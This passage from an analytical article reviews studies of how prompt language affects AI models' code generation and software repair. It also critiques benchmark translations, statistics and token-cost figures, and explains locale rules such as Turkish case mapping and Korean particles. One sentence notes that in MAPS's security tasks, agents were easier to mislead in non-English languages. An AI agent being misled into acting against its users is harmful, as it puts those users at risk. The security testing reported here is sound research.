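The researchers call the first group of models closed and the second open, but the first includes DeepSeek's V3 models, whose parameters are public. Size describes the difference better, since the models in the second group are small enough to run on a single computer. The medians also understate how much language affects the small models, because the smallest Qwen model solved so few problems that its spreads were close to zero. Excluding it raises the median spread on AtCoder from 6.6 points for all three small models to 11.9 for the other two.

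The 15.6 points for the larger models on LeetCode come mostly from the weak results of o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 in Japanese. On BigCodeBench, the spread is 7.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 11.5 for o3-mini (the median) and 37.2 for GPT-4o.

### Gaps that depend on the form of the prompt

GPT-4o's spread of 37.2 points between prompt languages on BigCodeBench is the largest in the study. Its low English and Chinese scores need explaining, but its Japanese score is ordinary, since o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 also solved about 57% of the tasks in Japanese. GPT-4o's programs had a median length of about 38 lines for Japanese prompts, 16 for English and 12 for Chinese, whereas DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 45 to 47 lines in every language.

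In the same study, Tokumasu and colleagues also translated the Japanese and Chinese prompts into English with Google Translate, DeepL and GPT-4o, and ran the models again. GPT-4o solved between 28.5% and 31.9% of the tasks with the Google Translate and DeepL translations. With its own translations, it solved 59.0% of the tasks translated from Japanese and 56.2% of those translated from Chinese, so it can solve more than half of the tasks in English. Since all of these prompts were in English, something other than the language must have changed, such as the layout of the prompt or an instruction about what to return. Llama 3.1 did much worse with GPT-4o's translations, solving 17.1% of the tasks translated from Japanese against 35.3% in the original Japanese, which also suggests that GPT-4o altered more than the language. The 37.2 points therefore don't measure how well GPT-4o understands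 English, Japanese or Chinese.

The weak Japanese results of the small models on AtCoder may have a similar cause. In the researchers' data, these models wrote much shorter programs for Japanese prompts, although the researchers concluded that program length hardly varied with the prompt language. At level D, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B wrote a median of 17 lines for Japanese prompts, 33 for English ones and 29 for Chinese ones. At level A, Llama 3.1 wrote 9 lines for Japanese prompts and 16 for both English and Chinese ones. The three larger models show no such pattern on AtCoder. An AtCoder program has to read its input and print its answer, so a model that writes only the function in the middle fails every test, even if it understood the problem. A difference in how the Japanese prompts asked for the program could have led the small models to do this.

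Tokumasu and colleagues repeated the AtCoder experiment in C++, with a prompt telling the model to include a main function, the part of a C++ program that runs first. This table compares the two experiments, again averaged over the four levels:

| Model | Python: English | Python: Japanese | Python: Chinese | C++: English | C++: Japanese | C++: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 76% | 75% | 71% | 75% | 71% |
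| o3-mini | 74% | 82% | 76% | 86% | 83% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 81% | 81% | 87% | 86% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 24% | 27% | 27% | 26% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 53% | 38% | 49% | 43% | 40% | 42% |

The gap between English and Japanese shrank from 15 points in Python to 3 in C++ for Qwen2.5-Coder, and from 8 points to about 1 for Llama. With Japanese prompts, o3-mini scored 8 points higher than with English ones in Python but 2 points lower in C++. The problem statements were the same in both experiments, so a model that understood Japanese poorly should have had trouble in both. The main-function instruction may explain the change, but Python and C++ also differ in many other ways. The Python results alone would have led a reader to overestimate the effect of Japanese on three of the five models.

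### Tasks from real projects in five languages

Afrin and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 230 Python and 230 Java tasks from CoderEval, which depend more on outside software than contest problems do. The prompt contained only the function's first line and description, because the surrounding project code is mostly in English and would have made the languages harder to compare. Leaving out that code also made the tasks hard, and no model solved more than 38% in any language.

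The researchers then added ClassEval, a benchmark of 100 Python classes. A class is a group of related functions, called methods, that share data. The model wrote each method, and a class counted as solved only if all its methods passed their tests. Claude attempted every class ten times, the other two models once. Asterisks mark results that differ significantly from English by the team's own test:

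| Benchmark | Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoderEval, Python | GPT-4o mini | 23.4% | 30.0%* | 22.4% | 24.1% | 23.9% |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 26.9% | 30.0%* | 26.0%* | 24.1%* | 25.3%* |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.1% | 31.0%* | 25.3% | 24.5% | 25.2% |
| CoderEval, Java | GPT-4o mini | 32.8% | 31.2%* | 33.6% | 32.3% | 33.4% |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 26.4% | 26.8% | 25.7% | 26.8% | 28.4%* |
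| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.1% | 32.3%* | 17.9%* | 35.0%* | 37.3% |
| ClassEval, Python | GPT-4o mini | 37.0% | 36.0% | 38.0% | 34.0% | 33.0% |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 41.0% | 45.0% | 39.0% | 36.0% | 38.0% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.8% | 11.3% | 10.2%* | 10.3%* | 8.3%* |

In the Python part of CoderEval, all three models did better in Chinese than in English, by 3 to 7 percentage points, or 7 to 15 of the 230 tasks. One task, for example, was to return every subclass of a given class, meaning every class built on top of it. A subclass can be reachable by more than one route. The program written for the Chinese prompt collected the subclasses in a structure that drops duplicates, and passed. The program written for the English prompt used an ordinary list, returned some subclasses twice, and failed. Both programs show a correct general understanding of the request.

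Afrin and colleagues suggest that the growing amount of Chinese-language material about Python may explain the advantage, but they cannot check what the models trained on. The prompts themselves could also explain it. Three models from three companies gained from the same hand-corrected Chinese text, and a translator who made a short, vague description slightly clearer would help every model. General familiarity with Chinese should also have produced an advantage elsewhere, but in Java, Chinese was 1.6 points below English for GPT-4o mini and 4.8 points below for Claude. On ClassEval, only DeepSeek-V3 did better in Chinese, by four classes in a single run, and on BigCodeBench every model did worse in Chinese than in English.

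On CoderEval, scores for the other three languages, Hindi, Spanish and Italian, differed from those for English by less than 3 points in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception is Claude with Hindi prompts in Java, where the pass rate fell from 37.1% to 17.9%, a loss of about 44 tasks. Claude did as well in Hindi as in English on the Python tasks, so it evidently understands Hindi descriptions of programming tasks. Claude's compilation rate was 15 points lower in Hindi than in English, which could account for most of the 19-point loss in Java, since a program that does not compile cannot pass a test.

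Claude's low scores on ClassEval, about a third of the other two models' scores, also look like a formatting problem. On CoderEval, the researchers had told Claude, but not the other two models, to write each method inside a class. On ClassEval, they inserted each generated method into an existing class before testing it, and a method already wrapped in its own class might not fit. If that happened, the drop from 12.8% in English to 8.3% in Italian could partly reflect how often Claude followed a particular format in each language. The drop is also small in absolute terms, at 4.5 classes out of 100.

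### Languages with less text

English, Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and Italian all have large amounts of text for training. Tokumasu and colleagues therefore ran the Python version of AtCoder in Thai, Slovak, Finnish, Bulgarian and Norwegian, each of which has less than 1% as much text as English in a large public collection of web pages. They translated the problems with DeepL and had no native speakers to check them. Averaged over the four levels, with English for comparison, the pass rates were:

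| Model | English | Thai | Slovak | Finnish | Bulgarian | Norwegian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76% | 50% | 64% | 55% | 18% | 25% |
| o3-mini | 74% | 63% | 49% | 54% | 51% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 69% | 71% | 69% | 80% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 2% | 21% | 9% | 20% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 53% | 36% | 38% | 8% | 31% | 32% |

Almost every score is well below the English one, and the losses are much larger than those for Japanese and Chinese. Llama 3.1 solved almost nothing in Thai, and Qwen2.5-Coder lost 45 points in Finnish. DeepSeek-V3.2, the newest model, lost the least. It scored 6 to 11 points below its English result in four of the languages and matched it in Bulgarian, while o3-mini lost 12 to 25 points.

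The researchers describe Bulgarian as weak and Slovak and Finnish as stronger. They hypothesize that Bulgarian text may split into more tokens, but this does not fit DeepSeek-V3.2, which did best of all in Bulgarian. That result also shows that the Bulgarian translations were good enough to solve the problems from, so bad translation cannot explain why GPT-4o solved only 18%. In the test by Peng and colleagues, GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 75% of the HumanEval-XL tasks in Bulgarian and 82.5% in English. Those tasks are easier, but the gap was 7.5 points, compared with 58 for GPT-4o. Since GPT-4o also produced the strange results on BigCodeBench, its Bulgarian and Norwegian scores may also come from a fault in the experiment.

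Unchecked translations could account for part of the smaller losses. AtCoder problems are long, with a median of 12 sentences in a sample of the hardest ones, and a single mistranslated condition can make a problem unsolvable. HumanEval descriptions are much shorter, and GPT-4's results on them varied little with the amount of text available in a language. When Peng and colleagues grouped their languages by available resources, GPT-4 solved 78.5% of the Python tasks in the group with the most resources, 78.8% in the middle group and 77.6% in the group with the least. Filtering out hard-to-translate tasks probably helped keep these averages close.

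Finnish is in the middle group and Bulgarian in the lowest of the three, but both have far more digital text than Zulu or most other African languages. For languages with very little text, the main evidence on code is the drop in GPT-4o's performance between the best and worst translations in mHumanEval. That drop reflects both the language and the bad translation, so it may not match what a programmer writing good Zulu would experience.

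None of these experiments on self-contained tasks used a model released in 2026. The newest model tested was DeepSeek-V3.2, which did about equally well in English, Japanese and Chinese on AtCoder but scored 15 points lower in Japanese on LeetCode. Poor Japanese is unlikely to explain that drop, since the model solved 81% of the AtCoder problems in Japanese.

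## How much does it matter when an agent repairs existing software?

The task description makes up most of what a model reads in a self-contained task, but only a small part when an agent repairs existing software. The agent mostly reads code, error messages and test results, which stay the same whatever the prompt language. This may be why the gap between languages in software repair has so far been small, or too uncertain to distinguish from chance. On tasks that consist mainly of ordinary text, agents' performance drops much more in languages other than English, although faulty translations account for part of that drop.

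### How an agent resolves a bug report

Suppose the shop in Izmir has a program that crashes when the customer list is empty, and an employee reports this in Turkish. The agent receives the report and the project's files, called a repository. It might search the files for "load_customers", open the file that contains this function, and run the program with an empty list to reproduce the crash. Python prints its error message in English, with the file and line where the program stopped. The agent edits that line, runs the project's tests, and tries again if any fail. Its finished set of edits is called a patch.

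The agent's software adds the result of each step to the text the model reads before the next one. If a Turkish bug report takes up 300 tokens and the files, error messages and test results take up 30,000, the report is about 1% of what the model has read by the end. The report will also contain some English, because people paste code and error messages into it. A model that misreads the report may still open the wrong file, but unlike a model writing a function in one attempt, it may notice its mistake when a test fails.

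The best-known test of this work is SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from faults that people reported on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. The agent gets the report and the repository as it was before the repair, but not the tests that will check its patch. According to *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a paper on one such agent, SWE-bench has the same rule for a successful repair as ByteDance Seed's benchmark. Researchers often use one of two smaller sets of Python tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that people selected for clear descriptions and reliable tests, and SWE-bench Lite has 300.

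### Software repair and other agent tasks in twelve languages

*MAPS* (Hofman, Brokman and colleagues, 2025) translated 805 agent tasks from English into Arabic, Brazilian Portuguese, Chinese, German, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. The tasks include 100 medium and hard repairs from SWE-bench Verified and 140 of the hardest problems from MATH, a set of school mathematics problems. Another 165 come from GAIA, which tests whether an assistant can find and combine facts from web pages and documents. The other 400 tasks test security.

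The researchers translated only the requests and left the code, documents and tools in English, because they expect most people who work in other languages to use English-language software and documentation. Google Translate produced a first version, and Cohere's Command A, a language model, revised it. If an automatic check found that the revision changed the meaning, the team kept the first version. The software hid code, web addresses and equations from both translators. Native speakers checked about a quarter of the translations and judged 94.2% of those still answerable. They checked only 20 repair tasks per language and judged 17 of the 20 in Japanese answerable.

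Each kind of task had its own agent and model. For the repairs, this was SWE-agent, which searches a repository, edits files and runs tests. The researchers ran every task three times in every language, and then repeated the experiment with GPT-5 mini in all the agents:

| Tasks | Model | English | Average of the other languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | o1 (December 2024) | 47.4% | 35.8% | 11.6 points |
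| | GPT-5 mini | 55.3% | 46.2% | 9.1 points |
| MATH | GPT-4 (April 2024) | 51.2% | 49.8% | 1.4 points |
| | GPT-5 mini | 82.0% | 81.1% | 0.9 points |
| SWE-bench | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 31.0% | 29.7% | 1.3 points |
| | GPT-5 mini | 32.0% | 31.7% | 0.3 points |

Most of these gaps match those Hofman and colleagues report. The exceptions are MATH with GPT-4, where they report 0.1, and GAIA with GPT-5 mini, where they report 10. For these two, the table gives the figures that result from averaging their scores for the individual languages. In the security tasks, agents were generally easier to mislead in other languages than in English.

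Kim and colleagues cite this SWE-bench result as a relative drop of 1.3%, and the captions in *MAPS* also use the word "relative", but the numbers are differences in percentage points. GAIA fell from 47.4% to 35.8%, which the captions give as 12%, but the relative drop is 24%. For SWE-bench, a loss of 1.3 points from 31% is a relative drop of about 4%. That is still small, as was the effect of swapping native for English instructions in Terminal-Bench-LILT.

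A gap of 1.3 points is about one task in 100. The three English runs with GPT-4.1 resolved 29%, 33% and 31% of the tasks, so repeating the same prompts changed the score more than switching languages did on average. With GPT-5 mini, Korean had the highest score (35%), and German, Italian, Portuguese and Russian also scored higher than English.

Readers cannot check the 1.3-point gap exactly from the published GPT-4.1 scores. The scores leave out Chinese, and the Portuguese average of 32.3% does not match its three runs, which average 28.7%. The ten listed languages give a gap of 0.7 or 1.0 points, depending on which Portuguese figure is right. An appendix also describes the task as judging a proposed patch rather than writing one. This is probably a mistake, since elsewhere SWE-agent edits files and the researchers score its work by running the tests.

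### Why GAIA suffered more than software repair

Hofman and colleagues attribute the difference to how much of the prompt is translated. A GAIA question is almost entirely ordinary text, while a SWE-bench prompt is mostly code. They found that the performance loss grew with the share of translated text, but they compared only four kinds of task, which also differ in many other ways.

A better test is to give the same agent two kinds of task. OpenDeepResearch with o1 lost about 12 points on GAIA but only 1.3 on MATH, so the agent and model alone cannot explain the difference. The small average loss on MATH hides larger losses in some languages. The mathematics agent with GPT-4 scored 6.5 to 8.5 points lower in Hindi, Japanese and Korean than in English, and slightly higher in six other languages.

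The researchers also looked at the tasks that an agent solved in English but failed in every other language. They used an automatic measure to compare the agent's first plan in each language with the English instruction. The English plan was the closest in 86% of the GAIA cases but in only 25% of the repair cases, which suggests the repair agent started in much the same way in every language. The measure may favour English plans, though, because texts in the same language tend to look more alike than texts in different languages.

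The scoring also differs. In a repair task, the same tests check the patch in every language. In GAIA, software compares the agent's answer with a stored answer, which the researchers also translated. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker, 2026) gives an example in which the right answer was "CUB", the Olympic code for Cuba. Machine translation into Arabic turned this into the word for a lion cub, so a correct answer would have counted as wrong.

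The three researchers at LILT corrected the GAIA translations from *MAPS* in Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese, with help from linguists, and ran GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on both versions. The corrections raised scores by 10.9 to 32.7 points. The average gap to English fell from about 34 points to about 13, and the remaining gaps ranged from 3.1 points for GPT-5.4 in German to 30.3 for Claude in Arabic. More than half of the original gap therefore came from the benchmark. The remaining 13 points are harder to interpret because the team also adapted some questions to local conditions, for example by replacing US highways with Korean ones, which may have made them easier or harder.

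Contamination could also make the language gap in software repair look smaller than it would be in a private project. SWE-bench uses popular projects whose repairs are public. A model trained on one of these repairs may need only a function name from the report to reproduce it, and that name is the same whatever language the report is written in.

### English and Chinese on 50 repairs

*Mythbuster* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a claim from social media that programmers can save up to 40% by writing their requests in Chinese. The study used 50 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, 22 of them from Django, a toolkit for building websites. A bilingual software engineer translated the issue reports. For each task, an agent had up to two hours and 1,500 steps to produce a patch. The models were MiniMax-2.7 and GLM-5, both from Chinese companies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini.

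Some runs ended in errors, and the researchers left these out when they calculated the pass rates. The last column of this table counts them as failures instead:

| Model | English | Chinese | Gap | Gap over all 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-2.7 | 33 of 50 (66.0%) | 24 of 39 (61.5%) | 4.5 points | 18 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18 of 50 (36.0%) | 12 of 46 (26.1%) | 9.9 points | 12 points |
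| GLM-5 | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 27 of 49 (55.1%) | 9.5 points | 8 points |

All three models did worse in Chinese, but none of the reported gaps is statistically significant. If the two languages are treated as separate samples, each gap has a margin of error of plus or minus 18 to 20 points. Ren and colleagues report only totals, so the more sensitive paired test can't be run. The agreement between the models adds little evidence, because all three gaps would fall in the same direction one time in four even if language made no difference, and all three models worked from the same translations.

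The missing runs matter most for MiniMax, which has only 39 scored runs in Chinese. Ren and colleagues say that errors left some runs with an empty or incomplete patch. Under SWE-bench rules, an empty patch is a failure because the fault is still there. If all 11 missing runs are counted as failures, MiniMax passes 48% of tasks in Chinese, nine fewer than in English. That difference would be significant in a paired test only if MiniMax solved no more than four tasks in Chinese that it failed in English. If all 11 runs would have succeeded without the errors, the Chinese pass rate would be 70%, higher than the English one.

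Ren and colleagues suspect that the longer Chinese prompts pushed the model towards its token limit. This seems unlikely, since the report is a small part of what an agent reads, and GLM-5 lost two runs in English but only one in Chinese. If the errors came from the connection to the model, they aren't evidence that Chinese affects its performance.

### What a solved task costs

Programmers pay for failed attempts as well as successful ones, so Ren and colleagues calculate the cost of a success:

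cost per solved task = average tokens per attempt ÷ pass rate

MiniMax used an average of 298,720 prompt tokens per attempt in English and 382,974 in Chinese. Dividing by the pass rates of 66.0% and 61.5% gives about 453,000 tokens per solved task in English and 622,000 in Chinese, or 1.37 times as many. For all three models, the ratios of Chinese to English are:

| Model | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per solved task |
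|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-2.7 | 1.28 | 1.37 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.09 | 1.50 |
| GLM-5 | 0.98 | 1.15 |

Comparing tokens per solved task is a sound method because it accounts for differences in pass rate. If a model uses the same number of tokens per attempt in two languages but passes 60% of tasks in one and 50% in the other, it uses 20% more tokens per solved task in the second. This appears to happen with GLM-5, which uses slightly fewer tokens per attempt in Chinese but more per solved task.

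The token figures are not reliable evidence, however. Multiplying MiniMax's average by the number of scored runs gives nearly the same total in both languages, with 298,720 × 50 = 14,936,000 tokens in English and 382,974 × 39 = 14,935,986 in Chinese. The totals also nearly match for GPT-5.4 mini (4,217,350 and 4,217,326) and GLM-5 (68,016,576 and 68,016,606). Rounding the averages would produce differences this small. The same is true of the output tokens.

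Separate sets of agent runs in two languages would not use the same number of tokens for all three models. The researchers probably had one total for each model and used the same amount for both languages, perhaps by splitting a combined bill in half. If so, the ratio of 1.28 for MiniMax is the ratio of scored runs (50 ÷ 39), and the ratio of 1.37 is the ratio of solved tasks (33 ÷ 24). The corresponding cost ratios for the other two models are 18 ÷ 12 and 31 ÷ 27. None of these ratios measures how many tokens the agents used in Chinese.

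Ren and colleagues counted the tokens in the English and Chinese versions of 23 reports from SWE-bench Lite, using several tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The Chinese versions needed 15% more tokens than the English ones with an OpenAI tokenizer, 6% more with Mistral's and 2.5% more with Qwen's, but 8% fewer with the tokenizer of an older GLM model. These differences would hardly affect the total for a repair. If the report makes up 3% of what the agent reads, making it 15% longer adds less than half a percent to the total. A saving of 40% would have to come from somewhere else, such as shorter reasoning or fewer steps.

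### When the surroundings change language too

In the repair experiments, only the request changed language. Three other studies from 2026 also translated the tools and data that an agent works with. None of them includes software repair, but they give some idea of what might happen in a project whose files are not in English.

*SEATauBench* (2026) adapts customer-service tasks to Southeast Asian languages. For one experiment that varied the language of the tool descriptions, it reports an average pass@1 of 68% when all the descriptions were in English and 55% when they were in a mixture of English, Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Chinese.

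In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps. They machine-translated the requests and the apps' contents into ten languages, and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. Every model did better in English, by 8.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 18.4 for a small Qwen model. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 82.7% of the tasks in English and an average of 73.6% in the other languages.

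Translation errors also contributed here. One English request concerned events whose titles begin with "Research", but the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions translated "titles" with a word for job titles. Claude failed all three attempts in each of those languages. The team used AI agents to find the cause of a sample of Claude's failures, and five people who reviewed 140 of these judgements agreed with 91% of them. By this estimate, Claude's own mistakes caused about 55% of its gap, translation errors 35% and faulty scoring 10%. Claude's mistakes included sending the wrong number of messages or making the wrong number of changes. A repair agent could make similar mistakes, such as editing a file it should have left alone.

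*BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan et al., 2026), the broadest of the three studies, puts 699 tasks into 23 languages, including English. The tasks cover services such as food delivery, travel planning, shopping and professional work. The team again translated the tools and data where this would not break the software. All five models did worse in languages with less available text. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 51.3% of attempts in high-resource languages, including English, and 44.8% in low-resource ones such as Khmer, Lao and Tamil. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 45.9% and 36.4%. Translation quality also fell from the high-resource to the low-resource languages, which may explain part of the difference.

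With more of the text translated, token counts rose much further than they could in a repair task. On the service tasks, the models read 1.7 to 2.1 times as many tokens in low-resource languages as in English, although the conversations were about equally long. On the shopping tasks, the agents also made 1.3 to 1.8 times as many tool calls. Kuang and colleagues suggest that the agents had to repeat searches because their search words did not match the product catalogue. An agent that searches a repository for "load_customers" avoids this problem because the name is the same in every language, but one that searches for a phrase in Tamil comments or documentation might run into it.

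## What happens when the software itself must handle another language?

The experiments on code generation and software repair changed the language of the request, but the finished programs still worked with numbers, English text or English-language projects. The shop in Izmir, however, needs a program that sorts Turkish names correctly, whatever language the programmer uses to ask for it. On the main set of coding tasks written around such local rules, the best model listed in September 2026 still failed about a quarter of its attempts.

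### Rules that English software can ignore

A text file is a series of numbers, and an encoding is the table that assigns a character to each number. Many older Arabic files use a Windows encoding in which 227 stands for م, while the Windows encoding for Western European languages assigns that number to ã. A program that uses the wrong table may run without an error and display nonsense. English text usually displays correctly anyway, because unaccented letters have the same numbers in nearly all of these tables.

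Unicode solves this problem for newer files, but it allows more than one way to store the same text. The Korean syllable 과 can be one character or a sequence of two, and both look the same on the screen. A program that checks whether two user names match needs to convert them to a single form, a process called normalization. In other programs, normalization can alter text that should stay the same. In one Japanese task, Kim and colleagues ask for a program that fits log messages into a narrow display by rearranging the text. Some Japanese characters exist in two versions that look alike but have different Unicode numbers, and normalization would replace one with the other.

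A program that handles Turkish customers' names needs Turkish rules for changing the case of those names and English rules for its own keywords. Python's standard conversion to lower case turns "Işıl" into "işıl" and "IŞIL" into "işil", so a search for duplicate customers would count one person twice. Applying Turkish rules everywhere causes other errors. Coding Horror's *What's Wrong With Turkey?* shows that "INTEGER" becomes "ınteger" under Turkish settings and no longer matches the keyword "integer". A user of PHP, a programming language for websites, reported that after a program switched to Turkish settings, PHP looked for a function called "getImageDir" under the name "getımagedir" and declared it undefined.

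The rules for displaying text depend on the script. Arabic runs from right to left, and its letters join up and change shape according to their position in a word. Drawing software that ignores these rules produces separate letters, often in reverse order. A text terminal gives each full-size Japanese character two columns and each Latin letter one, so "大阪DB" is four characters long but takes up six columns. A program that cuts lines of Japanese text after 40 characters will overflow a 40-column screen.

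Calendars differ too. Japan also counts years by the emperor's reign, so 2026 is Reiwa 8, and 2019 was Heisei 31 through April and Reiwa 1 from May. According to *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025), the strongest general models and models specialised in Japanese could do basic conversions, but most models struggled with harder tasks. In *SPAN*, Miao, Fu and Wei (2025) asked six models from 2024 and early 2025 to work out dates across six calendars, including the Islamic, Hebrew and Persian ones. The models averaged 34.5% when they answered in words. GPT-4o scored 95.3% when it wrote a short program that called a date-conversion tool, while OpenAI's o1 scored 59.3% by reasoning alone. Calendar problems may therefore be easier in programming than in conversation. But the questions named both calendars and the researchers supplied the tool, so GPT-4o did not have to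 notice that it needed to convert a date.

### A Korean sentence, worked through

Suppose a shop in Seoul wants to confirm purchases by text message, filling in the product from a database. In English, the template "You bought the {item}." works for both "book" and "apple". In Korean, the object of a verb takes a particle, a short ending attached to the noun. The particle is 을 if the noun ends in a consonant and 를 if it ends in a vowel. 책 (chaek, "book") ends in a consonant and 사과 (sagwa, "apple") in a vowel, so neither fixed template works for both words:

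| Template | 책 (book) | 사과 (apple) |
|---|---|---|
| {item}을 구매했습니다 | 책을 (correct) | 사과을 (wrong) |
| {item}를 구매했습니다 | 책를 (wrong) | 사과를 (correct) |

English has a similar problem with "a book" and "an apple", but a programmer can avoid it by writing "the". Some Korean software prints both particles, as in 책을(를), which readers understand but find clumsy.

A better program works out which particle to use from the last syllable. Unicode gives each Korean syllable its own number, or code point, starting at 44032, and sorts the syllables by first consonant, then vowel, then final consonant. Each combination of first consonant and vowel therefore occupies 28 numbers in a row. The first of these has no final consonant, and the other 27 have one each. Subtracting 44032 and dividing by 28 leaves a remainder of 0 exactly when the syllable ends in a vowel:

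- 책 has code point 52293. 52293 − 44032 = 8261 = 295 × 28 + 1. The remainder is 1, so the particle is 을.
- 과, the last syllable of 사과, has code point 44284. 44284 − 44032 = 252 = 9 × 28 + 0. The remainder is 0, so the particle is 를.

In Python, the whole rule takes one line:

```
particle = "을" if (ord(item[-1]) - 44032) % 28 else "를"
```

This line still fails on some product names. If the name ends in the digit 2, the formula gives a remainder of 6 and the program chooses 을, although Koreans pronounce the digit with a final vowel. If the file stores 과 as two characters, the last one gives a remainder of 18, so the program writes 사과을 instead of 사과를. The particle 로/으로, meaning "to" or "by means of", needs an exception. It is 으로 after every consonant except ㄹ (remainder 8), which takes 로, so "to Seoul" is 서울로.

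LILT's *The Hidden AI Coding Gap* (2026), a company blog post, reports a test in which models had to write a program that produced payment notifications from a payment log and a customer database. In English, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each succeeded in all five attempts. In Korean, GPT-5.5 succeeded once and the other two never did. A second task asked for a bar chart from an Arabic file in an old encoding. The three models succeeded in two, four and five of five attempts on a similar English chart, and in none, one and one on the Arabic version. In the failed Arabic attempts, they chose the wrong encoding, left the letters unjoined or labelled the chart in English.

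The fall from five successes to none is unlikely to be luck, but LILT picked these two tasks to illustrate a weakness, so they are little evidence of how often models fail at Korean or Arabic work in general. LILT also changed the language of the request and the data together, so a model could in principle have failed because it misread the Korean request, although LILT attributes the failure to the particles in its blog post.

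A model can also follow a rule in its own writing and still leave it out of a program. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) examined EXAONE, a small model from the Korean company LG, and found an internal pattern linked to whether a word ends in a consonant. Altering this pattern changed which object particle the model favored. A program has no such pattern, so its author has to remember to write the rule into the code.

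### 300 tasks with unstated rules

Terminal-Bench-LILT (Kim et al., August 2026), the benchmark behind the earlier comparison of native and English instructions, has 30 tasks each in Arabic, Chinese, Czech, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Serbian, Spanish and Turkish. For each task, an agent receives a request and files in the local language and writes a program at a command line. Tests then run the program on the supplied files and on new ones. In one Czech task, the program must break sentences into lines. Czech typography does not allow a line to end with a one-letter word such as "k" or "z", or to break between a number and its unit. The request gives a few such patterns and warns that there are others, which the tests check.

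A German task concerns sales tax, which is 7% for some products and 19% for others. The agent has to replace a faulty program that sorts products by keywords in their names. The last part of a German compound word usually determines what it refers to, so a Milchkanne is a can for milk. A program that looks for "Milch" would apply the 7% food rate to the can.

The rules had to be familiar to ordinary adults or programmers in the country. If a task involved law or medicine, the instructions had to cite or include the relevant reference. Fewer than 10% of the programmers who met the basic requirements passed the team's assessment to write tasks. Reviewers rejected about a quarter of the tasks they examined. An AI agent drafted about 10% of the final tasks, which people then reviewed.

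The team ran six models five times on each task. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 63.1%. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 61.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 60.2%, while their predecessors Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 passed 55.9% and 56.8%. GPT-5.4 was far behind, at 31.2%. The results for the top three models, ordered by their average, vary widely between languages:

| Language | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | Average |
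|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 69.3% | 69.3% | 66.7% | 68.4% |
| Spanish | 74.0% | 60.7% | 68.7% | 67.8% |
| Serbian | 72.7% | 66.0% | 61.3% | 66.7% |
| Czech | 60.7% | 64.0% | 68.7% | 64.5% |
| Arabic | 69.3% | 62.7% | 59.3% | 63.8% |
| Chinese | 53.3% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 60.9% |
| Japanese | 70.7% | 57.3% | 52.7% | 60.2% |
| Korean | 58.0% | 58.7% | 57.3% | 58.0% |
| German | 51.3% | 56.7% | 50.0% | 52.7% |
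| Hindi | 51.3% | 52.0% | 52.7% | 52.0% |

Hindi and German have the lowest scores for every model, although Japanese ties with Hindi for Claude. German has far more digital text than Serbian, so the amount of training text cannot explain this order. Differences between the tasks probably explain it. Of the 30 German tasks, 17 fall into a broad category of cultural and other rules, such as tax rates and legal citations, compared with 5 of the 30 Serbian tasks. The top three models passed 56 to 58% of their attempts in this category, but 65 to 71% in text conversion, which includes normalization and switching between scripts.

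Kim and colleagues suggest that text conversion is easier because existing software libraries handle much of it. They call text handling, which includes search and user names, the hardest category for every model. But that category has only 18 tasks, and Gemini scored almost the same on it (55.6%) as on cultural tasks (55.7%).

The best model also changes with the language. GPT-5.5 leads Gemini by 13.4 points in Japanese and trails it by 11.4 in Chinese. With 30 tasks per language, that is a difference of four tasks in Japanese and three or four in Chinese.

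### Changing only the instructions

This table gives the detailed results of the comparison between native and English instructions. Each figure is the pass rate with English instructions minus the pass rate with native ones, in percentage points:

| Model | German | Hindi | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.7 | +1.3 | −0.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −3.3 | +6.7 | −4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +4.0 | −5.3 | −6.7 |

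English instructions raised the score in four of the nine comparisons and lowered it in five. Each comparison involves 150 attempts in each language. If every attempt were as unpredictable as a coin toss, chance alone could shift the difference by up to 11 points in either direction, so none of the nine differences is clearly more than chance. On average, scores were 0.8 points higher with native instructions, with a margin of error of at most 4 points. English instructions are therefore unlikely to improve scores much on average on these tasks. Results might differ for the other seven languages.

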